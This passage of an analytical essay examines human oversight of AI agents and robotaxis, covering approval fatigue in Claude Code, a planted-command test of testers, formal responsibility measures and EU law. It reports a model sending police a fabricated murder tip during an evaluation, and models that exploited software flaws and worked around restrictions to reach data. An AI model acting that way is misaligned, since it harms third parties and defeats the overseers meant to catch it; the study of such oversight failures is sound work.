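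The interviews took place in July and August 2025, twelve of the developers worked at one company, and most were giving agents fairly small tasks. The study recorded what developers said they did and didn't measure how many faults they missed. It is good evidence that skilled people take shortcuts, but weak evidence of how much damage those shortcuts cause.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put more of the blame on how companies design the agents, and summarise the effect on users as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks for approval so often that approving becomes a reflex. Over months, users lose the skills they would need to judge the work.

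If a developer trains an agent by counting users' approvals as evidence that it did well, tired users who approve everything will train it to produce confident, easily skimmed plans. Later versions could then become harder to supervise without anyone intending it.

The argument about overload and reflexive approval is strong, because it fits both the older experiments and the new data on approvals. The claim about lost skills is less well supported. Some of the evidence comes from studies of quite different activities, such as one of brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions instead of returning results for a person to evaluate, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their reply is plausible, but nobody has yet followed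 supervisors of agents for long enough to know.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for permission by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this figure passed 40 per cent by a user's 750th session, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5 to 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The figures do not measure whether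 they interrupt at the right moments, so this could be better or worse supervision.

Supervisors who approve 97 per cent of commands are not necessarily careless. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 per cent. Giving supervisors commands they ought to reject is the way to find out whether they are paying attention.

Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it had let through.

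Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, which now runs the automated check instead of permission requests by default for most subscribers. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a programmer protecting a client's database. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups contained different people, which may account for part of the drop.

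Even if programmers on real projects did four times as well, they would still miss nearly half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had already named this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer that knows this cannot fairly treat a click on "approve" as proof that the user accepted the risk. The user is still to blame for a careless approval, but the developer knew that most people would probably make one.

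The same users were much more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste rather than safety, but people evidently read the plans. A developer that wants real supervision would do better to ask a few questions that deserve thought than hundreds of trivial ones.

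### The Philadelphia tip

Supervisors who review an agent's work afterwards do not have to react in time, but someone still has to do the review. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide.

The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

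Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It found the tip on 28 September, told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published a report on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. That limited the harm, but by luck rather than through Anthropic's supervision. If a detective had received the tip in July, they could have spent weeks on it before anyone at Anthropic knew.

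The tip was one of several incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited software flaws to run commands on servers and worked around restrictions to reach data. It says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Citing the New York Times, Stan (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed.

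Nobody here had to stay alert for hours or decide within seconds, which are the usual excuses for an inattentive supervisor, and the evidence was in Anthropic's own records the whole time. A person reading those logs might well have missed one odd tip among many ordinary runs, because people tend to overlook rare targets. But the company decided what the model could do on live websites and how soon anyone would search the logs. It could have blocked form submissions or programmed an alert for any form sent to a government site. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", which amounts to admitting that its monitoring could not do so before.

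The case for blaming the company is clearer in Philadelphia than in the Austin bus incident. In Austin an agent gave a wrong answer, but the public accounts of the Philadelphia case identify no individual who looked at the tip and failed to act on it.

### What makes supervisors better

Several of the experiments that expose these weaknesses also show how to reduce them. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance no longer declined. They also did better when they were told after each jump whether they had caught it. Breaks are expensive if a company has to pay two people for every seat, but much cheaper if supervisors do other work during them.

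The flight simulator results suggest that supervisors should occasionally see the automation fail. A company can plant false problems among the real ones instead of making its cars less reliable. Airport security already does this with X-ray machines that insert pictures of weapons into the images of passengers' bags, then notify the screener that they were tests.

Planted cases also make the target less rare. Wolfe and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), found that rarity mainly makes people readier to answer "no", while their ability to tell targets from clutter changes little. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback raised detection again for a while afterwards, but also increased false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile for a robotaxi at a school bus, since a false alarm means an empty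 car waits for no reason, while a miss could mean it drives past children.

Interfaces can also make people think before they accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, or to wait for it, or to ask for it. They followed wrong recommendations less often than people who were given a recommendation with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction will tend to choose one with which people follow more wrong recommendations.

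Reminders to pay attention don't always get drivers to intervene when they need to. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested such reminders on a track. After half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving, the car in front swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

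Companies like such reminders because a camera can verify where a driver is looking. But the driver also has to believe that the car might not stop, which a camera can't check. Alerts work only when the system detects its own failure in time. Uber's car in Tempe did not, and the model in Philadelphia gave no alert about what it was writing.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many of these measures, including planted errors, breaks, rotation between tasks and a rule that nobody who gains from approving an agent's work should be the one to approve it. They don't estimate how much the combination would help. They also warn that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to punish people. Supervisors who fear punishment may learn to spot the tests rather than real dangers.

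The strongest measured improvement for software agents came from taking routine decisions away from people. That is sensible where an automated check catches 89 per cent and a person catches 14 per cent, but it leaves people with the decisions the check cannot assess. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although they will now get less practice at reviewing.

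### How much care is reasonable

It would be odd to call a mistake negligent if most attentive people would have made it, and many of the mistakes in the experiments were of this kind. But a mistake can be common either because people can't avoid it or because they don't make the effort to.

Courts have long refused to excuse an unreasonable practice just because it is common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, writing that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By the same reasoning, a programmer cannot defend a reckless approval just by pointing out that 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers also approved a dangerous command. The programmer would have to show that people who tried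 hard also failed to spot the danger.

A missed signal never proves by itself that someone watching many systems was complacent, because even the best division of attention leaves some signals unseen, as Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency*. To show that the supervisor was at fault, an employer would need to compare where the supervisor looked, which eye-tracking or screen logs could record, with where a well-organised person would have looked.

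A single wrong answer is also poor grounds for blame. Suppose careful agents misjudge one request in 500, and each agent answers 100 requests a day. Each will then make about one mistake a week. Waymo's policy of "instant decertification for mistakes" would eventually decertify all of them, and the company would learn little about who was careless unless it also looked at error rates. Retraining an agent after a mistake may still be worthwhile.

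None of this lowers the standard for the company, which can see every agent's mistakes. If it knows that its agents misjudge one in ten school buses, the company acts unreasonably by relying on a single agent's answer, even though each agent acted reasonably.

### An experiment that would separate effort from ability

The 50-agent test could show whether other agents would have made the same mistake, but not whether they could have avoided it by trying harder. To help settle that, a company could plant requests with known answers in its agents' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and offer half of the agents a large bonus for each one they get right. The bonus should also depend on their answers to routine requests, or agents could earn it by answering "Yes" to every request about a bus.

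If mistakes fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, lack of effort would explain most of them, and it would be fair to expect more of individual agents. If they fell only to 18 per cent, the agents were already doing nearly all they could, and the company should change the images, the question or the time allowed. The experiment could also vary how long an agent has been on shift and how rare the dangerous cases are.

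A large fleet could supply enough requests for this comparison. Researchers would need about 200 planted requests in each of two groups to distinguish reliably between error rates of 10 and 20 per cent. If they planted one in every thousand requests, to keep the dangerous cases rare, the comparison would take 400,000 requests in all. Waymo would reach that total in 20 weeks if one in twenty of its 400,000 weekly trips needed a human answer.

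Programmers could take part in a similar trial on their own projects, with a harmless command disguised as a dangerous one. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they would have something real to protect. In both trials, the participants should know that tests exist and that nobody will face discipline over the results. Otherwise the people most worried about their jobs would behave differently, and the researchers wouldn't be measuring how careful they ordinarily are.

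## How much a supervisor contributes to an outcome

A supervisor's counterfactual contribution is the difference their presence makes to the chance that a harm occurs. It depends on which cases they see as well as how well they judge them. Even a supervisor who judged every case perfectly would prevent little harm if dangerous cases rarely reached them.

### Ten thousand actions

Suppose a company's software agents take 10,000 actions in a month, 100 of which will do harm unless someone stops them. A supervisor reviews a random 2 per cent of the actions before they take effect and catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones they review. On average, two of the 200 actions they review are harmful, so they prevent 1.2 harms a month. Of the 98.8 harms that still occur, 98 come from actions nobody reviewed.

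The company then replaces the random selection with alerts that show the supervisor half of the harmful actions. The supervisor still catches 60 per cent of those they see, so they now prevent 30 harms. Of the remaining 70, they saw and missed 20 and never saw the other 50.

The supervisor's contribution is the fraction of harmful actions that reach them multiplied by the fraction of those they catch. The company raised the first fraction from 0.02 to 0.5, which made the supervisor 25 times as useful with no change in their skill. Under random review, even a supervisor who caught every harmful action they saw would prevent only two harms a month. Whoever designs the alerts therefore largely determines how much the supervisor can contribute. The designer probably affects the second fraction too, since people miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare.

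Better alerts also expose the supervisor to more blame. The supervisor's misses rise from 0.8 to 20 a month, and the logs show that each of those harmful actions was on their screen. A manager who judged supervisors by their misses would think this supervisor had become much worse.

Supervisors can also cause harm, as the Austin agent may have done. Suppose the supervisor's interference turns one in every 100 harmless actions they review into a harmful one. Under random review, they would look at 198 harmless actions and cause about two harms, which is more than they prevent, so the company would do better without a supervisor. If they still reviewed 200 actions a month but used the alerts, they would cause 1.5 harms and prevent 30.

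### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's contribution by asking how well someone could predict the outcome from the machine's output alone. The less predictable the outcome is, the more the human must have contributed.

They measure this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has an entropy of zero. If *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's output, then:

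Human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know what the machine reported. The human share is 0 if the report removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and 1 if it removes none.

Suppose a machine recommends "go" for half of all cars and "wait" for the other half, and a supervisor follows each kind of recommendation 90 per cent of the time. Half the cars go, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the supervisor's share is 47 per cent.

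| How often the supervisor follows the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 97% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The formula measures how independent the supervisor is, not how useful they are. A supervisor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. One who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score zero, because the recommendation would still predict every outcome. Douer and Meyer avoid such cases by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of both the machine's information and their own, which a court could not assume about a real supervisor.

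Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets while a person makes the final decision on every attack. The human share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and it was close to zero when the machine was three times as good. The share was the same whether the person had to approve each attack or could only veto it.

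Their explanation is that a rational person follows the better detector. They conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major roles, which is a good reason to distrust job descriptions as evidence of influence. But the share is an average over many decisions, so a person with a veto may have a low share and still be the only one who could have stopped a particular, obviously wrong attack.

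The human share was much higher when the person and the machine gave different weights to mistakes. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, this difference raised the human share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. A supervisor who gives more weight than the software does to passing a school bus, and less to delaying a passenger, could therefore contribute a lot even while being less sensitive.

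### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People do not always use machines as well as the model assumes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) measured how far people depart from the model in two experiments, using the same factory inspection task as in their later study of actors and observers. Sixty students each used a weaker and a stronger alert system. The researchers made the items easier to tell apart for some students than for others, so some were good at the task and others poor.

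| Student's ability | Alert system's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model's largest error was underestimating the share of responsibility of poor students with a strong alert system. These students should have followed the alerts nearly every time, but they trusted their own judgment too much. Overruling a system that was usually right increased their share of responsibility and made their combined accuracy worse than the system's alone.

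In the second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two strong systems, one of which flagged almost every defective item but also raised many false alarms. The model predicted that the human share would rise from 12 to 73 per cent with that system. It actually rose from 43 to 85 per cent.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. The model put the conditions in nearly the right order, but a high correlation is weak evidence that the predicted shares were the right size. The prediction was more than 30 points too low for a weak human with a strong machine, which is the condition most like supervising a mature fleet.

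The students' sense of responsibility closely matched their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. They judged their responsibility far more accurately than the people in the simulated drone study who felt responsible when they had only two options, perhaps because the students saw after every trial whether they had been right. Even so, how responsible they felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

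### Judging a single decision

An average share cannot show who was responsible for one particular accident, so Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They begin with the bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned, but Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, since many warning systems constantly raise false alarms.

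The first measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the danger, one from the machine's report alone, one from the person's own observation alone, and one from both together. The person's share is larger when the combined estimate is closer to the one from their observation alone. The second measure is how reasonable the decision was, given everything the person knew.

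In Douer and Meyer's worked case, one item in five is a real problem, and the system flags an item. The flag alone implies a 72 per cent chance of a real problem, while the person's own observation alone implies 1 per cent. Together they imply 8 per cent, and the person's share of the information is 79 per cent. The person dismisses the alert, and the item turns out to be a real problem. By their measure, the dismissal is still fully reasonable. A person who always dismissed the alert in this situation would be wrong about eight times in 100, even though none of those decisions was bad.

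A technical weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units used to measure payoffs. The score equals *e* raised to the power of the difference in expected value between the chosen action and the best one. In the worked case, acting on the alert would have been worth 16 points less than dismissing it, so acting scores almost zero. If an expert measured the same payoffs in units 100 times larger, the difference would be 0.16 and the score would be 85 per cent. The expert could therefore make the same decision look absurd or nearly sensible by choosing the units. The expected values are safer evidence, because changing the units does not change which action is best.

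Comparing expected harms also reveals a problem with the question in Austin. Suppose that driving past a bus that is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then proceed only if the chance that the signals are active is below about one in 1,000. But the agent had only to say whether they were active. An agent who thought the chance was 10 per cent could honestly reply "No", because the signals were probably off, even though the car should have waited. If Waymo's software treated "No" as clearance to proceed, it relied on an answer that did not establish whether the risk was low enough.

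### Degrees of responsibility and blame

People usually treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give it degrees. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is:

1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's action made the difference. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. An action that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

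If the car in Austin would have kept waiting without the agent's "No", that answer was decisive and the agent's degree is 1. Waymo's decision to let a single answer release the car also has a degree of 1, assuming a second check would have stopped the car. The two degrees add up to 2, so they can't serve as percentages of the damages.

If the car was about to set off anyway, the agent's answer would have mattered only if something else had also changed. The agent's degree of responsibility then falls to 1/2, at least in a simple model. Chockler and Halpern show how much the degree depends on the model with an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but it can be 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. An expert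 on the Austin incident would face a similar choice about how to model what the car was about to do.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a part with a degree of 1 has no backup. On this reading, the agent's high degree partly reflects a weakness in Waymo's design. If the car had asked three agents and followed the majority, and all three had made the Austin agent's mistake of answering "No", each would have a degree of 1/2 because no single answer would have been decisive.

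They define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what that person knew before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though nobody knows which. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

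If the Austin agent was sure the car would act on the answer, the agent's blame is the probability they gave to the signals being active. If the stop arms were out of frame and the agent thought there was a 5 per cent chance, the blame is 0.05. But an agent who had not looked might also have thought 5 per cent. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a court to use what the person *should* have known, as it might with a doctor who was unaware of a drug's well-documented side effects. If anyone who looked would have been 95 per cent sure that the signals were active, the careless agent's blame is 0.95. That probability has to come from outside the formula, and most of the dispute would be about it.

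The definition is more useful for comparing the agent with the company. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 questions a year about buses with active signals, and careful agents get one in 500 wrong. If an agent knows only that error rate, their blame for a single wrong answer is 0.002. The company can expect two wrong answers a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. If a second check would have caught every mistake, the company's blame for letting at least one car pass a bus is 0.86, which is higher than the agent's because the company can see the fleet's total.

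A later refinement could undo this advantage. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a version that also considers how normal each event was, because people more readily call unusual events causes. An agent's wrong answer is unusual, whereas the software may act on single answers every day. An analyst who ranked causes by how unusual they were would tend to choose the agent and overlook the design, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

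### Dividing the blame among several parties

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several methods for producing shares that could serve as percentages. The methods divide the gap between what a group achieved and the best it could have achieved among its members.

Suppose the company with 10,000 actions could have used alerts that bring half the harmful actions to review, and its supervisor could have caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions reviewed instead of 60. With both improvements, they would have prevented 45 harms a month instead of 1.2, so the shortfall is 43.8. The supervisor's improvement alone would have prevented 0.6 more harms a month, and the company's alone would have prevented 28.8 more.

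The simplest method, marginal contribution, assigns each party the harms it could have prevented by improving alone. This leaves 14.4 of the 43.8 harms unassigned, because preventing them required both parties to improve.

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could improve. The supervisor prevents 0.6 more harms by improving first, but 15 more by improving after the company has installed the alerts, because there is then much more to catch. The supervisor's average is 7.8, and the company's is 36.

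Triantafyllou and colleagues' own method, average participation, takes each group of parties that could have improved together and divides the improvement it could have achieved equally among the members who matter to it. It then averages these shares over the groups.

| Method | Harms assigned to the supervisor | Harms assigned to the company | Supervisor's share of the total assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
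| Marginal contribution | 0.6 | 28.8 | 2% |
| Shapley value | 7.8 | 36.0 | 18% |
| Average participation | 7.5 | 16.9 | 31% |

The supervisor's share ranges from 2 to 31 per cent on identical facts, depending on which published method is used. Lawyers for the supervisor and the company could each cite a method that gives the figure they prefer.

Each method also has a known fault. Marginal contribution assigns no blame when no party could have improved the outcome alone. Average participation leaves much of the shortfall unexplained. The Shapley value can give someone more blame for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues showed this in a simulation where one agent steered and another could override it, with a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent did not receive the least blame when it responded best to its actual partner, because the Shapley value also depends on how that agent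 would have done with a better partner, when many of its overrides would have been unnecessary. A supervisor who intervenes often because the software is bad could be given extra blame for the same reason.

They also prove that no method can do all four of the following: assign the whole shortfall, blame equal contributors equally, assign no blame to those who made no difference, and never raise anyone's blame for performing better. Whoever picks a method has to decide which of these to give up, and that is a judgment about fairness.

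Knowledge also matters, because parties who could have prevented a harm together may not have known enough to do it. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) describes four visitors who drop pills of poison or antidote into a king's wine. Too much antidote is also lethal, and the king dies. No visitor could have saved him alone. The paper identifies the smallest groups that could have saved him given what their members knew, then divides responsibility within each group using a method based on the Shapley value. An agent who sees one image and a designer who never sees the street may be in a similar position, each able to prevent an accident only with the other's help.

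### Actions that depend on earlier actions

These calculations become harder when one party acts in response to another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote. Standard definitions of causation count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without it.

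A company may act like this assassin, though without the intent to harm, if it releases less cautious software because a human will be there to help. Comparing that software with and without its supervisor would exaggerate how much safety the supervisor adds. A fair comparison would be between the supervised software and whatever the company would have released if it had no supervisors. That software might have kept the car waiting behind the bus.

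Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of causation that accounts for such responses. When they applied their corrections to a simulated card game, the maximum total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. They also point out that two causal models can fit the same observed probabilities but give different results for what would have happened if someone had acted differently. More data of the same kind would not settle which model is right.

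Later work tries to trace these effects in more detail. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later choices from the part that passes through the environment. In the Austin case, this would separate the agent's "No" from what the car's software did with it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends Shapley shares to systems whose behaviour is partly random, and adds a formal language for reasoning about them. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) takes a measure of how far road users restrict one another's possible movements and applies it to groups. These methods are useful to an investigator with full logs, but the investigator can't use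 them to find out what an agent in Michigan saw.

### What the numbers leave out

Every figure here depends on error rates that must be measured. In the invented company, the supervisor's contribution depends almost entirely on the 60 per cent detection rate, but no real supervisor has one fixed rate. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates Douer and Meyer's model on an operator's job, notes that many roles have too few people for a systematic survey. Waymo should be able to avoid most of this difficulty by using its logs.

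Douer and Meyer's original model also assumes that conditions stay the same, so it is a poor guide to a supervisor's contribution late in a shift or just after a power cut begins. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) developed a version for changing conditions. They found that the human share can be very sensitive to changes in a person's abilities, such as those caused by fatigue. They call this effect a "Responsibility Cliff", and an average over the whole shift would hide it.

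The most important thing that causal accounts of contribution omit is duty. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility by what a person caused and what they believed they could avoid. He concedes that this definition doesn't cover a ship's captain, whose position makes them responsible for everything that happens on board. Similarly, a supervisor who sleeps through a shift in which no alert arrives contributes nothing to any harm, but has still broken a promise. A causal model can also omit the choice of supervision ratio. If the analyst treats the ratio as a fixed background condition, the company that chose it will seem to have contributed nothing.

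### Using the numbers in court

A court first needs the record of the particular event. If the logs show that a harmful action never reached the supervisor, the supervisor's average detection rate is irrelevant to that harm. If the action did reach them, a test like the 50-agent one can show how often other supervisors would have caught it.

When records are incomplete, someone has to estimate how people behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame. They propose a rule, named after the jurist William Blackstone, that uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame. This is a good rule for supervisors, who do not control the records. A company that controls the records should not benefit from the rule, because it would then have a reason to keep poor ones.

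Averages also matter because of how courts decide causation. In most civil cases, as Douer and Meyer explain, a claimant only has to show that something was more likely than not. When the invented company uses random review, 98 people a month are harmed by actions nobody saw. Alerts would have given each of them a 30 per cent chance of escaping harm, preventing about 29 harms a month, but none of the 98 could show that choosing random review over alerts probably caused their own.

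A victim whose case the supervisor saw but failed to catch has a stronger claim. If the case was no harder than average, another supervisor would have had a 60 per cent chance of catching it, so the victim could prove causation, but would still have to prove carelessness. Strictly applied, the ordinary rule would let victims recover from the supervisor, who missed 0.8 harms, but not from the company, which could have prevented 29. A court could avoid this by awarding each of the 98 victims 30 per cent of their loss, as some American courts do for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of survival.

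An expert witness should present the results of several methods and say what each one assumes. In the invented company, the supervisor was the smaller contributor to the shortfall under all three methods. An expert could fairly testify to that, but it would be misleading to say that the supervisor's share was 18 per cent. The jury would still have to decide how much to raise the supervisor's share of the blame if they had been watching television, or lower it if they had spent months asking the company for better alerts.

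## When occasional oversight is meaningful and when it is nominal

The supervisor who reviewed a random 2 per cent of the invented company's actions prevented 1.2 of its 100 monthly harms, yet the company could truthfully tell customers that a person oversees its agents. Such oversight is close to nominal, which means it exists on paper but gives the supervisor no real chance to change the outcome. Philosophers, psychologists and lawmakers have proposed tests for telling nominal oversight from meaningful oversight, and these tests can give different results for the same job.

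### Control over the whole system

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep such control before anyone had defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since that person may only push a button whenever a light comes on.

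Their definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A robotaxi that stopped for school buses only when the traffic around it stopped would have the same weakness.

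Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap. A robotaxi company would have a similar gap if its engineers knew how often the cars misread buses and relied on remote agents to catch the mistakes, but the agents had never seen the error rate.

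This definition covers the whole arrangement, so a fleet could satisfy it even with a useless supervisor, as long as the engineers understood the cars and accepted responsibility for them. The definition is therefore a better guide to who should answer for a system than to whether its supervisor protects anyone.

### What the supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the supervisor. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person can do this only when four conditions hold.

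The supervisor needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option". They also need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, including what each possible intervention would do. They need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who loses self-control while overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the supervisor needs fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and have no conflicting aim that matters more to them.

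Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. On their account, an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a particular job requires.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the operating company to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it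 too much. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, but almost nothing about intentions.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

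Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern most of the systems that remote supervisors watch. Cars and drones come under separate product laws, to which the EU intends to add corresponding requirements. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. A coding agent that edits a programmer's files would usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

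European data protection law already has a relevant rule, but it covers only decisions about people. With some exceptions, they have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company cannot avoid the rule by paying somebody to click "approve", according to the 2017 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* from the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of European regulators. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how far a human was involved, and at what stage.

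*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) states that the concept still has not been fully defined. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, considers human involvement effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). A reviewer who has the full authority required but never uses it fails this test.

### A clear question

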